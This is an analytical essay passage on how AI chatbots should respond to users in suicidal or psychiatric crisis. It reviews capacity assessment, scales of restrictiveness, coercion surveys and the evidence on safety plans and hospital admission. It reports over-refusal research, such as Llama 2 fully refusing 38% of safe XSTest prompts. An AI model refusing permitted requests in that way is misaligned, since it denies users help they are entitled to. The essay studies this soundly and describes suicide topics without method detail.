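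The chatbot could first ask, "Chosen for what?" It could then explain that stopping lithium suddenly can bring on a relapse, and add, "I'm not sure I put that clearly. How would you explain it to a friend?" This checks her understanding and treats any misunderstanding as a fault in the explanation. To check appreciation, it could ask what happened the last time she missed doses and whether she thinks it could happen again. To check reasoning, it could ask what she hopes will be better without lithium, and how stopping tonight compares with asking her doctor about a lower dose. Near the end, it could ask what she has decided to do tonight. It should also ask how much she has slept and whether she has drunk any alcohol, mentioning that either can change how a decision feels.

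Suppose she answers that the residency starts on Monday and lithium makes her hands shake too much to paint. She relapsed in 2019 after stopping, knows it could happen again, and would rather risk that than lose the chance. This may be unwise, but she has shown all four abilities as far as text allows, so the model has no good ground for treating her as incapable. It should tell her plainly that it thinks stopping suddenly is dangerous, suggest calling her clinic about the tremor, and describe the early signs of relapse.

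Suppose instead that she has not slept for four nights. She says that lithium is for sick people and that the radio has confirmed she is cured. At one point she says she will stop taking it tonight, and at another that she stopped last week. Her appreciation now looks badly impaired, and her account is inconsistent. The model still should not tell her that she lacks capacity, because it can't know that and she would probably end the conversation. It could say that four nights without sleep is concerning in anyone, ask her not to change her medicine before talking to the clinic or a crisis team, and offer to help her write down what to say. If she mentions feeling confused or physically unwell, she needs urgent medical help.

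MacIntyre and colleagues describe a capacity evaluation as an intervention with risks and side effects. Eight questions in a row would feel like an interrogation, but two or three, chosen for the ability most in doubt, will often be enough. Nobody appears to have tested whether questions like these distinguish users who have capacity from those who do not.

### When capacity stays unknown

Such a conversation often won't show whether the user has capacity. The presumption of capacity then implies that the user keeps the final say, while Feinberg's theory allows a brief interference to find out. English law combines the two. Under section 48 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, the Court of Protection may make an interim order if it has reason to believe that a person lacks capacity and it is in their best interests to act without delay. A lasting order requires proof that the person lacks capacity.

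A company could follow the same pattern and first look for a step that would be acceptable whether or not the user has capacity. A warning, a direct question or a request to wait until morning would qualify, because a capable user can ignore them and an incapable one may benefit. A message to her sister would not qualify, because it would wrong a capable user who wanted privacy. Messaging her sister would be much easier to justify if she had asked ChatGPT, while she was well, to do so after several nights without sleep. The company could then follow her instruction without judging her current state of mind. Trusted Contact does not yet let users leave such instructions.

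A human reviewer may recognise a joke or a delusion that the model missed, but reads the same text and cannot see whether the user is drunk. If the doubt about capacity matters enough, the company needs to get the user to someone who can examine them, and should not have its own staff guess at a diagnosis.

Sometimes there is no time to establish whether a user has capacity. If they have taken an overdose and are becoming confused, waiting for proof would mean waiting until they are unconscious. An emergency call is justified even though their capacity is unknown, because paramedics can assess them and death is irreversible. The call should convey both the danger and the uncertainty about capacity, so that responders do not treat a chatbot's guess as a finding.

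## How restrictiveness could be measured

Choosing the least restrictive adequate step requires a way to tell which of two steps restricts a user more. No published scale appears to do this for chatbots. Researchers in psychiatry and child welfare have worked on measuring restrictiveness since the early 1980s. Some rated how restrictive the places where people live or receive treatment are, and others asked patients how free they had felt.

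### Rating the setting

*Measuring Restrictiveness of Psychiatric Care* (Ransohoff, Zachary and colleagues, 1982) was an early attempt. In it, 31 mental health professionals rated six dimensions of treatment, such as legal status, and 33 treatment alternatives within them. The professionals agreed closely, with an alpha (a measure of consistency that usually runs from 0 to 1) of 0.92 for the importance of the dimensions and 0.99 for the alternatives. They thought limits on physical freedom mattered most. That result applies poorly to chatbots, because almost nothing a chatbot company does, short of calling the police, limits physical freedom.

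Ten years later, Hawkins, Almeida and colleagues (1992) introduced the Restrictiveness of Living Environments Scale (ROLES) in *A Scale to Measure Restrictiveness of Living Environments for Troubled Children*. They defined restrictiveness as the limits placed on a person's movement or choice by a building, its rules, and its conditions for entry and exit. They sent this definition to 389 child care professionals with a list of 27 settings, including the child's own home. The 159 who replied rated each setting on a ten-point scale, and these ratings determined the setting's value on ROLES. A child's score is the value of the setting where the child lives, so an agency can easily check whether children in its care are moving to less restrictive settings.

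The weakness of ROLES is that it scores a setting by its name, regardless of how restricted the young person is there. The *ROLES Revision Project Plan*, by the American child welfare organisations Pressley Ridge, Girls and Boys Town and Casey Family Programs, points out that some young people have more freedom in foster care than they had at home. Others live at home with an electronic monitor that stops them from leaving at certain hours, but ROLES gives them the same score as any other teenager living with their parents.

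A scale for chatbots could easily repeat this mistake. "Refusal" can mean declining to give one detail while continuing the conversation, or sending only a stock message. A notice to a relative can contain one sentence or a full transcript. A scale that lists only "refusal" and "notice" would leave out these differences, which may matter more to the user than whether the response is a refusal or a notice.

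The three organisations therefore planned a new instrument, the Restrictiveness Evaluation Measure for Youth, that would record the actual limits in each programme. It covers restrictions on activities, movement and social contact, along with the burden of the treatment itself. Rauktis and Huefner (2009), in *Measuring Restriction of Living Environments for Children and Youth*, reported results for 602 young people. They used Rasch analysis, a statistical method that estimates how severe a limit each item represents and turns ranked answers into a scale with equal intervals. They also examined whether items behaved differently across settings and kinds of children. They then sorted the responses into four levels:

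| Level | Typical limits | Typical settings |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Few or none | Independent living, living with family or friends |
| Moderate | A few limits on activities | Regular foster care, young children living with their parents |
| Elevated | Time limits on internet use and on seeing friends | Group homes, treatment foster care |
| High | The strictest limits on activities, movement and company | Most residential treatment centres, youth detention, emergency shelters |

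The levels overlapped, so Rauktis and Huefner recommend the full measure over the four labels when precision matters.

A young child at home falls in the moderate group because parents properly restrict small children. The revision plan had already suggested that the measure might eventually need separate norms for each age. The same limit can take much more from one person than from another. An adult whom ChatGPT wrongly places in its teen version loses freedoms that a thirteen-year-old would not normally have.

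The plan's definition of restrictiveness also has a flaw that a company could copy without noticing. It refers to the ways in which adults have anticipated "the limits that need to be made" for a young person's safety, development and treatment. This assumes the limits are necessary, which the least restrictive alternative principle is supposed to test. Hawkins and colleagues' definition is better because it describes only the limits. An emergency shelter and a detention centre can then share a level even though they exist for different reasons, and whether each is justified can be judged separately.

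Both instruments started with the views of professionals. The three organisations explained that starting with providers was simpler because providers would probably agree with one another more than young people would. The organisations did not assume that providers were more accurate, and they planned to test the measure with young people later. High agreement among professionals, like the 0.99 in 1982, shows only that they see restrictiveness in the same way.

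### Asking the person

The MacArthur Admission Experience Survey takes the patient's side. It consists of 16 items about coming into a psychiatric hospital, nearly all of them true-or-false statements. Five of them make up the Perceived Coercion Scale. In substance, the patient says whether they

- felt free to do what they wanted about coming in
- chose to come
- had the idea themselves
- had a lot of control over whether they came
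- had more influence than anyone else over the decision

Each "false" answer adds a point, so scores run from 0 to 5. Six other items concern threats and force, and three concern "voice", meaning whether the patient had a chance to give an opinion and whether it mattered.

In *Perceived coercion in psychiatric hospital admission* (2017), Golay, Semlali and colleagues tested a French translation on 152 inpatients in Lausanne, 46 of whom had been admitted involuntarily. The five items were reasonably consistent (an alpha of 0.80). When 43 patients answered again within two weeks, their scores correlated at 0.76 with the first set. Involuntary patients scored about one and a quarter standard deviations higher than voluntary ones. Scores also correlated at 0.56 with patients' answers on a ten-step ladder of coercion. In *Perceived coercion in psychiatric inpatients* (2024), Păun, Pavel and colleagues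 gave a Romanian version to 137 patients and found the same three-part structure.

These results show that the survey measures something stable that is related to legal status. It is not the same as legal status, because even voluntary patients can report a lot of coercion, according to earlier research that Golay and colleagues review. How coerced patients feel also depends on how much information staff share and whether patients take part in the decision. So two users could receive the same refusal from a chatbot and feel differently about it, depending on whether the chatbot had first taken account of what they said.

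However, a low score for perceived coercion doesn't prove that a step was mild. Someone who never learns that a reviewer read their messages will report no coercion. In Meng and colleagues' study, people with severe cognitive impairment also rarely complained about restrictions, perhaps because they no longer noticed them. Perceived coercion must therefore be measured alongside a record of what happened, not in place of one.

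The survey is also limited to admission. *Pathways to experienced coercion during psychiatric admission* therefore paired it with the Coercion Experience Scale, which covers what happens to patients afterwards. The scale is a longer questionnaire about humiliation, pain, isolation, fear and other effects of a particular coercive measure.

### Where patients and staff disagree

Reisch, Beeri and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Attitudes to Containment Measures of Patients, Health Care Professionals*, asked 435 patients, 372 staff and 230 relatives at three Swiss psychiatric hospitals how acceptable they found 11 containment measures. All three groups most disliked the net bed, an enclosed bed that Swiss hospitals do not use. Mechanical restraint (straps or belts) came second and seclusion (isolation in a locked room) third.

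They differed most over forced injections of sedatives. The table gives average ratings on a five-point scale, where a higher number means stronger rejection.

| Measure | Patients | Staff | Relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical restraint | 3.51 | 3.13 | 3.65 |
| Seclusion | 3.08 | 2.49 | 3.05 |
| Forced injection | 3.07 | 2.03 | 2.72 |
| Being held by staff | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.65 |
| Transfer to a locked intensive care ward | 2.69 | 2.29 | 2.24 |

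Staff found a forced injection more acceptable than holding a patient down or transferring them to a locked ward, while patients found it less acceptable than either. Reisch and colleagues suggest that staff see the injection as treatment. A hospital that ranked its options by staff opinion would sometimes choose the measure that patients mind more and call it less restrictive. Patients' circumstances also affected their ratings. Among the 82 who had been compelled to enter hospital, the average rating was 3.57 for forced injection and 3.15 for seclusion.

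Hotzy, Jaeger and colleagues (2019), in *Attitudinal variance among patients, next of kin and health care professionals*, analysed responses from the same survey and found that differences between hospitals explained up to half of the variation in staff attitudes, but at most 6% of the variation among patients and relatives. Staff seem to get used to whatever their workplace does. Reviewers at an AI company might likewise come to see reading private conversations as trivial because they do it all day.

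Attitudes towards a measure may differ from the experience of it. Georgieva, Mulder and Whittington (2012), in *Evaluation of behavioral changes and subjective distress*, studied 125 patients on a Dutch ward after staff had used coercion on them. In a simple comparison, overall distress did not differ significantly between seclusion, involuntary medication and combinations of measures. After the researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics, involuntary medication was the least distressing and least humiliating.

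The two studies measured slightly different things, so this result may not contradict the Swiss patients' answers. Of the 18 Dutch patients who received only medication, 14 took it by mouth, whereas the Swiss patients were asked about an injection without consent. The Dutch comparison was also small, with distress scores from at most 11 patients in the medication group. The 40% of patients who refused to fill in the questionnaire or left hospital first tended to be more unwell and less cooperative, so the people who minded most may be missing.

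Georgieva and colleagues also had to add three questions to the Coercion Experience Scale, about being held, getting medication against one's will, and side effects. The scale was designed to compare seclusion with mechanical restraint, so it left out much of what might be unpleasant about medication. A questionnaire written with one kind of restriction in mind will make other kinds look milder than they are.

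The answer can also depend on when researchers ask. *Effects of Seclusion and Restraint in Adult Psychiatry*, a systematic review, reports two trials in which patients showed no significant preference between seclusion and restraint, but a year later, patients in one of them judged mechanical restraint more harshly than seclusion. *Novel Approaches Needed* concludes from interviews in several countries that most patients, though not all, find mechanical restraint the most intrusive measure. An average ranking may therefore not fit an individual patient. For example, a patient who fears being alone may prefer being held by staff to sitting in a locked room.

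### The dimensions of a step

These studies suggest that a single number leaves out most of what people disagree about. For a chatbot company, at least seven features of a step seem worth recording separately.

| Dimension | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Options blocked | What the user can no longer do | A ban ends access to the service |
| Information withheld | What the user asked for and did not get | A refusal to explain how drugs interact |
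| Privacy lost | Who learns what about the user | A reviewer reads a whole conversation |
| Duration | How long the effect lasts | Stricter settings stay on for months |
| Irreversibility | What the company cannot undo | A relative cannot forget a message |
| Advance consent | Whether the user agreed to this step beforehand | A user names a trusted contact while well |
| People affected | How many users the step reaches | Software scans every conversation |

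Advance consent changes how much the other losses count. A message to a user's sister reveals the same facts whether or not the user chose her as a contact in advance, but it takes away much less of the user's control if they did.

The number of people affected should count when assessing a policy, but not in the score for one user. If a company added up burdens across users, a helpline banner that slightly annoyed a million people could look worse than sending armed officers to the wrong house. Reporting both the burden on each person and the number of people affected avoids this by showing that scanning imposes a small loss on everyone, while a police referral imposes a large loss on very few.

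### Steps that add to freedom

All these dimensions measure only losses. Griffiths and West object to this in *A balanced intervention ladder*, their reply to the Nuffield Council's ladder of public health policies. They argue that the Council's ordering assumes an extreme form of "negative liberty", the idea that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them. On that view, doing nothing always leaves people with the most autonomy. They propose a ladder with two sides, one for interventions that reduce autonomy and one for those that increase it. They add that even Mill's version of negative liberty would put some interventions on the positive side.

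A chatbot that helps a panicking user write down three people to call has interfered very slightly and given the user more options. On a scale that starts at zero and only goes up, this would score no better than silence. The two-sided ladder is better because it can count that gain, but a company could abuse it. The company might argue that reporting a user to the police increases their autonomy, since a dead person cannot choose anything, and subtract that gain from the loss of privacy. A heavy restriction could then get a low score. It would be safer to record gains and losses in separate columns and never subtract one from the other. Survival already counts in the measure of how much a step protects, so a company should not count it again as freedom.

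Dawson makes a different objection in *Snakes and ladders*, that the Council's ladder does not consistently order interventions by how restrictive they are. It ranks building a cycle lane as more restrictive than providing information, though a new lane restricts nobody. It also ranks disincentives as more restrictive than incentives, but he sees no reason why taxing tobacco should interfere with people more than paying them to stop smoking. He concludes that there is no clear metric for ranking the rungs "beyond a vague idea" that some things are more restrictive than others.

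He also notes that the bottom rung of the Council's ladder, its mildest step, combines doing nothing with monitoring, which may require a lot of activity. The objection is even stronger for chatbots, where monitoring means that software, and sometimes staff, examine private conversations.

Dawson argues more broadly that nobody can judge liberty in isolation, because changing how much of it people have also affects their welfare and fairness between them. He is right that a restrictiveness score cannot determine what a company should do. But a company without a score will still trade liberty against welfare and fairness, and outsiders will find it harder to see what it gave up.

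### A worked example

The following scores are invented. Each step gets a score from 0 to 4 on four dimensions. Withheld information is counted under blocked options to keep the table short. The last two columns show the total with equal weights and the total with blocked options weighted four times as much as each other dimension.

| Step | Options blocked | Privacy lost | Duration | Irreversibility | Equal weights | Blocked options × 4 |
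|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Notice to a relative | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Ban | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 21 |
| Police referral | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 14 | 23 |

With equal weights, the refusal scores 4 and the notice scores 7, so the refusal is less restrictive. If blocked options count four times as much, the refusal scores 13 and the notice still scores 7, so the notice is less restrictive. A company that disliked refusing could choose the second weights, and a company that disliked contacting families could choose the first. Each could then claim that its preferred step was the least restrictive.

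Some comparisons hold for any positive weights. The police referral scores higher than the notice on all four dimensions, so it is more restrictive. The referral and the ban both score at least as high as the refusal on every dimension. Economists and decision theorists call this dominance. Establishing it requires only the order of the scores on each dimension. Adding up the scores also assumes that moving from 0 to 1 means as much as moving from 3 to 4, which nobody has shown for any dimension in the table.

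Dominance cannot rank the refusal against the notice, but the scores do reduce the disagreement to one question. Let *b*, *p* and *i* be the weights on blocked options, privacy and irreversibility. The two steps last equally long, so duration cancels out, and the refusal is more restrictive only if 3*b* > 3*p* + 3*i*, or

***b* > *p* + *i***

People can rank the two steps without agreeing on exact weights. If a group agrees only that privacy matters at least as much as blocked options, and that irreversibility matters a little, the notice must be the more restrictive step. If they can't agree even on that, the company should admit that it cannot rank the two and, where there is time, ask the user which they would mind less. The user's answer settles the ranking for that user, which is all the company needs. A ranking is enough for the rule of choosing the least restrictive step above a threshold,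 but weighing protection against restrictiveness requires numbers.

### What AI developers measure now

AI researchers have measured over-refusal, in which a model refuses a request it could safely have answered, more than any other restriction. Paul Röttger and colleagues released an early test, XSTest, in 2023. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The researchers sorted answers into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused about another 22%.

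Justin Cui and colleagues followed in 2024 with OR-Bench, which uses language models to generate test questions on a much larger scale. It has 80,000 safe prompts that look harmful, in ten categories that include self-harm and violence. About 1,000 of them form a harder subset. OR-Bench also includes 600 harmful prompts to detect models that answer everything. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the safe ones too. A 2025 successor, FalseReject, added 16,000 prompts in 44 categories, with reasoned answers that developers can use for training.

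The early scores come from models that companies replaced long ago, so they are a poor basis for judging a current chatbot. The design is still useful, especially the pairing of safe and unsafe prompts, because with only safe prompts a model could get a perfect score by never refusing.

OpenAI changed what it rewards as well as what it tests. In August 2025, alongside GPT-5, it described a method called safe-completion training. Earlier training had taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer or refuse. The new method judges the answer itself. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs, each answer gets a score for safety, *s*, and one for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

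***r* = *h* × *s***

With invented numbers, a curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A partial answer that explains the danger, leaves out the risky detail and suggests another way to reach the goal might earn 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. A full answer with dangerous instructions would earn 1 × 0 = 0. The model therefore learns to be as helpful as it safely can. OpenAI reported that the method made answers safer and more helpful than refusal training did, particularly for questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses.

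Within a single reply, this comes fairly close to the least restrictive alternative principle, because the model's reward falls when it withholds more than safety requires. But *h* measures how useful the answer is, and a useful answer can still restrict the user in ways the reward does not capture. For example, the reward is the same whether or not a reviewer later reads the conversation or the company tells a parent about it.

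Over-refusal benchmarks have the same gap. Suppose two companies run models that answer every safe prompt in OR-Bench. One deletes its logs quickly and contacts nobody, while the other passes hundreds of conversations a day to reviewers and keeps a permanent flag on each account. Both would get a perfect score. The benchmarks also use prompts already classified as safe or unsafe, so they cannot show whether a refusal was excessive for a user who might be in danger. A model that answers but adds the same helpline message six times counts as compliant, whatever the user thought of it.

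A benchmark score can improve while restrictions it doesn't count become more common. One of the three Swiss hospitals, in Monthey, has not used locked seclusion rooms or straps since it abolished them under a policy that began in 1967. Hotzy and colleagues report that its staff hold patients down instead, usually while giving them medication by force. Patients who might run away have to wear hospital clothes so that the police or the public can recognise them. The hospital has no reliable figures on how often this happens, and the questionnaire did not cover it. If the public judges AI companies mainly by how rarely their models refuse, the companies will have a similar reason to rely on monitoring and disclosure, which no public benchmark counts.

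### A plan for measuring it

A company could build a fuller measure from three sources: its own logs, surveys of users, and appeals.

The logs should describe each step by its features and not only by its name. For a notice to a contact, they should include what the message revealed, whether the user received a warning, and whether the user had chosen the contact. For a ban, they should include how long it lasted and whether the user could still export their data. The company should also record which milder steps staff rejected and why. It should write down the aim before anyone scores the options because, as Dawson points out, someone who wants a more restrictive policy can always change the aim until only that policy achieves it.

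Most of these records can be codes and timestamps, with no text from the conversation. A company that kept every sensitive chat to study privacy would add to the loss of privacy it was trying to measure.

Surveys would cover what the logs can't. The five MacArthur items are easy to adapt, for example to "I had a lot of control over what happened next". They would not be enough for the most restrictive steps, such as sending police, because almost everyone who received a police visit would score 5 out of 5. Golay and colleagues found that the items on threats and force were most informative about patients who had felt more pressure than average, while the items on voice were most informative about patients who had felt less able than average to give an opinion. A chatbot survey should include both kinds, as well as questions about embarrassment, lost trust and trouble at home. The company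 should test the questions on users from several countries. Rauktis, Henriques and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the restrictiveness of Portuguese residential care for children and youth*, had to revise a measure of restrictiveness in care before it suited Portugal.

The company could check the survey as the hospitals did. Users who had agreed in advance to the message their contact received should report less coercion than users who had agreed to nothing, and the same person should give similar answers two weeks later. If neither happens, the survey is not measuring what it should. The company should also ask its reviewers the same questions. A large gap between their answers and users', like the one over forced injections, would be a reason not to let reviewers set the weights.

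Nobody should send a questionnaire to someone in the middle of a crisis. Waiting a week or two would be kinder, and a second survey several months later would pick up changes of mind like the one about mechanical restraint. Banned users would need to get both surveys by email, because they can no longer see messages in the app.

Many people will not reply, so the company should show how much the missing answers could change the result. Suppose 100 users had a relative notified, 60 answered the survey, and 15 of those felt strongly coerced. That is 25% of those who replied, but the figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the other 40 felt strongly coerced, to 55%, if all of them did. Publishing only the 25% would give a false impression of precision. These numbers are invented, but the 40% share of missing answers is the same as in the Dutch study.

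Appeals show which decisions users thought worth contesting and which ones the company reversed, so they also help estimate false alarms. They are a weak measure of restrictiveness on their own, because few of the users Anthropic bans appeal, and the rest may have accepted the decision, opened another account or given up. Users also can't appeal a step they don't know about. The time from a ban to a successful appeal would be more informative than the number of appeals, because it shows how long people lost access for no good reason.

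An outside researcher could combine the three sources by following a random sample of cases of each type of step, including some in which the company decided to do nothing. With the users' permission, the researcher could compare the log entries, the users' reports and the outcomes of any appeals. To learn how much weight to give each type of step, the researcher could describe two of them, such as a refusal and a notice to a relative, and ask users which they would mind more. Answers will vary, so the company should publish the spread as well as the average. If 60% of users would prefer the refusal and 40% the notice, making refusal the default would suit most users, but letting each user choose would suit more.

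## Whether lighter steps work and how often heavier steps misfire

To apply an effectiveness threshold, a company needs to know what each step achieves. Researchers have counted suicide attempts after several light steps, but clinicians delivered nearly all of those steps. Tests of chatbots mostly score what the model writes. A better reply may lead someone to call a friend or put off acting on a plan, but nobody can tell from the reply alone whether it did.

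### Safety plans and follow-up calls

Among light steps, the safety plan has the best evidence. Barbara Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied it in emergency departments run by Veterans Affairs, the US health service for former military personnel. Staff at five departments wrote plans with 1,186 suicidal patients and phoned them afterwards, while 454 patients at four other departments received usual care. Over the next six months, 3.03% of the first group and 5.29% of the second showed suicidal behaviour (Healio, 2018). The rate was about 43% lower in the first group, which amounts to one fewer person showing suicidal behaviour for every 44 who made a plan.

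The study did not assign these patients at random, although *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* calls it a randomised trial. NEJM Journal Watch notes that the researchers chose the comparison departments retrospectively and all the patients were well enough to go home. The first group also received an average of 3.7 phone calls each, so the plan may not be the only cause of the better results.

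*Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 800 people in two American jails who had attempted suicide or intended to within the past month, and followed the 655 who were released. Both groups received a year of monitoring and emergency referrals. One group also made a safety plan in jail and was due at least four calls from the same clinician. That group had 1.82 suicide events (attempts, preparations and related hospital stays) per person per year, 42% fewer than the other group's 3.11.

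However, the share of people who had no events was almost the same with the plan (45.3%) as without it (46.6%). Much of the difference seems to come from people in repeated crisis, since 3.5% of the plan group had ten or more events, compared with 8.6% of the others. The plans may therefore do more to interrupt a series of crises than to prevent the next one. Only three people were known to have died by suicide, too few to compare the groups.

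The University of Zurich's *Brief Interventions Reduce Risk of Renewed Suicide Attempt* reports that Stephanie Homan and colleagues pooled 36 randomised trials of brief help for adults who had already attempted suicide, with about 9,500 participants in total. People who received the help were 28% less likely to make another attempt over roughly ten months. The Mental Elf's *Brief interventions after suicide attempts*, an appraisal of the review, rates that finding as moderately certain. The effect was strongest for short courses of therapy. Contact by phone or letter is closer to what a chatbot company could offer, but the evidence on it was sparser and more mixed.

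Research on caring letters gives good reason for caution about remote contact. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Jerome Motto sent former patients short notes that asked for nothing in return, and those who received them were less likely to die by suicide. Later results have been weaker. According to MDedge, an analysis of 186,514 callers to the Veterans Crisis Line found no link between the letters and deaths or suicide-related events, though callers used outpatient care more. Penn State describes a military trial in which the messages had no significant effect on the main outcomes, although people who received them made fewer suicide attempts.

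Finding people at risk is not enough. ED-SAFE, a study of American emergency departments, first introduced universal screening, then added safety planning and phone calls. Ivan Miller and colleagues reported in 2017 that screening alone made no measurable difference to later attempts. The full package reduced later suicidal behaviour by 20%, according to NIMH's *Emergency Department Intervention Reduces Adult Suicide Risk*. A company that gets better at flagging users but still sends them the same banner may be repeating the screening-only phase.

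The evidence for teenagers is thinner. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* cites a trial in which a family crisis session that included a safety plan raised attendance at follow-up care from 76% to 92%. Higher attendance is a change in behaviour, but it doesn't show that suicide attempts fell.

### Crisis lines and automated replies

Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to American crisis lines at the start and end of their calls. Callers' intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain all fell during the call. Among the 380 callers the researchers reached some weeks later, hopelessness and pain had fallen further but intent to die had not. The study had no comparison group, because denying help to suicidal callers would be unethical, so some callers might have felt better without the call.

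A helpline number protects people only if they use it, and Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock (2019) tested a way to get more people to do so. They worked with Koko, which now supplies the safety plan in Claude. When software detected a crisis in someone's post, that person received either a standard referral or a short automated exchange about what might stop them from calling. People who got the exchange were 23% more likely to report later that they had used a crisis service. This is the closest available test of whether discussing a helpline works better than just showing its number, but it relied on users' own reports and did not measure suicide attempts.

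No published trial appears to have randomly varied a general chatbot's crisis replies and tracked what users did afterward. There is slightly more evidence on digital safety plans. *Impact of Digital Safety Plan Activation on Subsequent Emergency Departments Visits* cites pilot studies in which app-based plans reduced suicidal thoughts, but follow-up lasted no more than three months. The plan a Claude user fills in alone in five minutes lacks the clinician and the phone calls, so the 42% reduction from the jail trial cannot be assumed to apply to it.

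OpenAI has published one figure on changed behaviour. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports the company's finding that in nearly half of teenagers' conversations with a break reminder, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. There was no comparison group without reminders, so the figure could mostly reflect teenagers who were about to leave anyway. OpenAI could easily check this by withholding the reminder from a small random group. It could test crisis replies in a similar way by showing some users a banner and others a banner plus a direct question, then asking both groups a week later whether they had contacted anyone.

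### Limits on access to lethal means

The strongest evidence for restriction comes from changes to the physical world. Jane Pirkis and colleagues (2013) pooled nine studies of barriers and similar structures at places known for suicides by jumping. Deaths at those sites fell by 86%. Some people went to nearby sites instead, where deaths rose by 44%, but from a much lower base. Most of the reduction remained, and all deaths by jumping in the cities concerned fell by 28%.

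Britain restricted the size of paracetamol packs in 1998. Keith Hawton and colleagues (2013) estimated that deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales were 43% lower over the next eleven years than expected from earlier trends, or about 765 fewer deaths. In Sri Lanka, the overall suicide rate halved in the decade after the government began banning the most toxic pesticides in the mid-1990s. Neither country ran a controlled experiment, and other changes in the same period may have contributed. But the Sri Lankan rate covers every method, so people switching methods would not alone have lowered it.

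These measures work because many suicidal crises pass. Richard Seiden (1978) traced 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. His finding also supports forceful intervention when someone is already acting on a plan, although his study had no comparison group either.

A chatbot's refusal to describe methods is only weakly comparable to a physical barrier when the same facts are a search away. Someone turned back by a barrier has to find another place, travel there and stay determined throughout, whereas someone refused by a chatbot may lose less than a minute. Limits on the size of tablet packs also apply in every shop, while one company's refusal does not affect other sources.

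Information can still affect what people do. Peter Marzuk and colleagues (1993) studied New York City after a best-selling suicide manual appeared. Deaths by the method it recommended rose from 8 to 33 in a year, but the total number of suicides did not rise, so the book seems to have changed only which method some people used. If a chatbot steered people towards a more lethal method than the one they would have used, more of them could die. A chatbot can also do things that a web page cannot, such as fitting its advice to the user's circumstances and solving problems as they come up. These are good reasons to refuse instructions, and refusing restricts the user only slightly. But refusal alone is probably not effective enough for someone in danger.

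The barrier evidence better supports a reply that asks whether the user has something dangerous within reach and whether a friend could look after it tonight. The veterans' safety plans included this step. Giving the item to a friend puts distance between the person and the means, and it restricts only people who agree to it.

### Hospital admission and police visits

Patients who have just left psychiatric hospitals have very high suicide rates, but hospitals admit people because they are at risk, so the rates alone cannot show whether admission helps. Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy (2025) studied involuntary admissions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where some doctors are much more likely than others to uphold an admission. Because chance largely determines which doctor a person sees, the researchers could estimate the effect of admission on patients whom one doctor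 would admit and another would release.

For patients whom some doctors would admit and others would not, admission nearly doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose in the three months after the evaluation. It also nearly doubled the chance of being charged with a violent crime. The researchers found signs that admission disrupted work and housing. The result comes from one county and does not apply to people whom every doctor would admit. But the borderline group is the relevant one for a chatbot company, which will often be unsure about a user.

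Admission probably helps some people and harms others. Eric Ross and colleagues (2024) studied records of almost 200,000 emergency and urgent care visits by suicidal veterans. They estimated that choosing whom to admit by predicted benefit could reduce later suicide attempts by 16% and admissions by 13%. Most of the admissions in the study were presumably voluntary. Nobody has yet shown that a hospital can achieve these reductions in practice.

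The evidence on police welfare checks is weaker. Nobody appears to have compared suicide rates among people who received a visit and similar people who did not. Visits sometimes end in violence. In the *Washington Post*'s database of fatal police shootings in the United States, roughly one in five of the people killed appear to have had a mental illness. That figure is not the death rate for welfare checks, most of which end without injury. The death rate can't be calculated because nobody publishes the number of checks.

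Crisis lines provide some evidence on how often an unwanted visit is necessary. Gould and colleagues (2016) examined 491 calls from people whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk. By talking with callers, counsellors got them to help keep themselves safe in about 76% of calls. They sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about 25%. The counsellors were trained people who could hear the caller, and the study did not establish how the callers fared afterwards.

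Where health workers can respond instead of police, a company should ask for them. Denver began sending health workers instead of police to some emergency calls in 2020. Thomas Dee and Jaymes Pyne (2022) found that reports of the minor offences the programme targeted fell by 34%, with no detectable rise in violent crime, but they did not measure suicides.

### Fear of the consequences

Some people hide suicidal thoughts because they expect a heavy response. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber (2020) surveyed 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent gave practical consequences as a reason, above all involuntary hospitalisation, which many expected even if they admitted only to mild thoughts. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were smaller or they understood what would trigger it. The survey included only people who had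 concealed suicidal thoughts, so it cannot show how common concealment is.

In an experiment by Carol Ford and colleagues (1997), 562 American teenagers listened to a recording of a doctor's visit. Of those who heard an assurance of confidentiality, 46.5% said they would be willing to disclose sensitive matters, compared with 39% of those who heard none. When the promise was unconditional, 72% said they would be willing to come back, compared with 62% when its limits were explained. These were stated intentions about an imaginary doctor, but a chatbot company faces a similar problem, because explaining when it will alert someone may drive away some of the people it hopes to reach.

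Pressure inside the conversation can have a similar effect. Doctors once asked suicidal patients to sign contracts promising not to harm themselves. *Safety Planning* finds no evidence that the contracts work, and warns that patients may hide a wish to die for fear of disappointing the clinician. A chatbot that refuses to continue until the user promises not to harm themselves is asking for much the same contract.

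For threats to others, some evidence supports Justice Clark's prediction in *Tarasoff* that a duty to report would make violence more likely. Griffin Edwards (2014) compared American states before and after they adopted such duties, and estimated that mandatory ones increased homicides by 5%. Other changes in crime could have biased this estimate, and the increase may reflect therapists avoiding dangerous patients as well as patients avoiding therapists.

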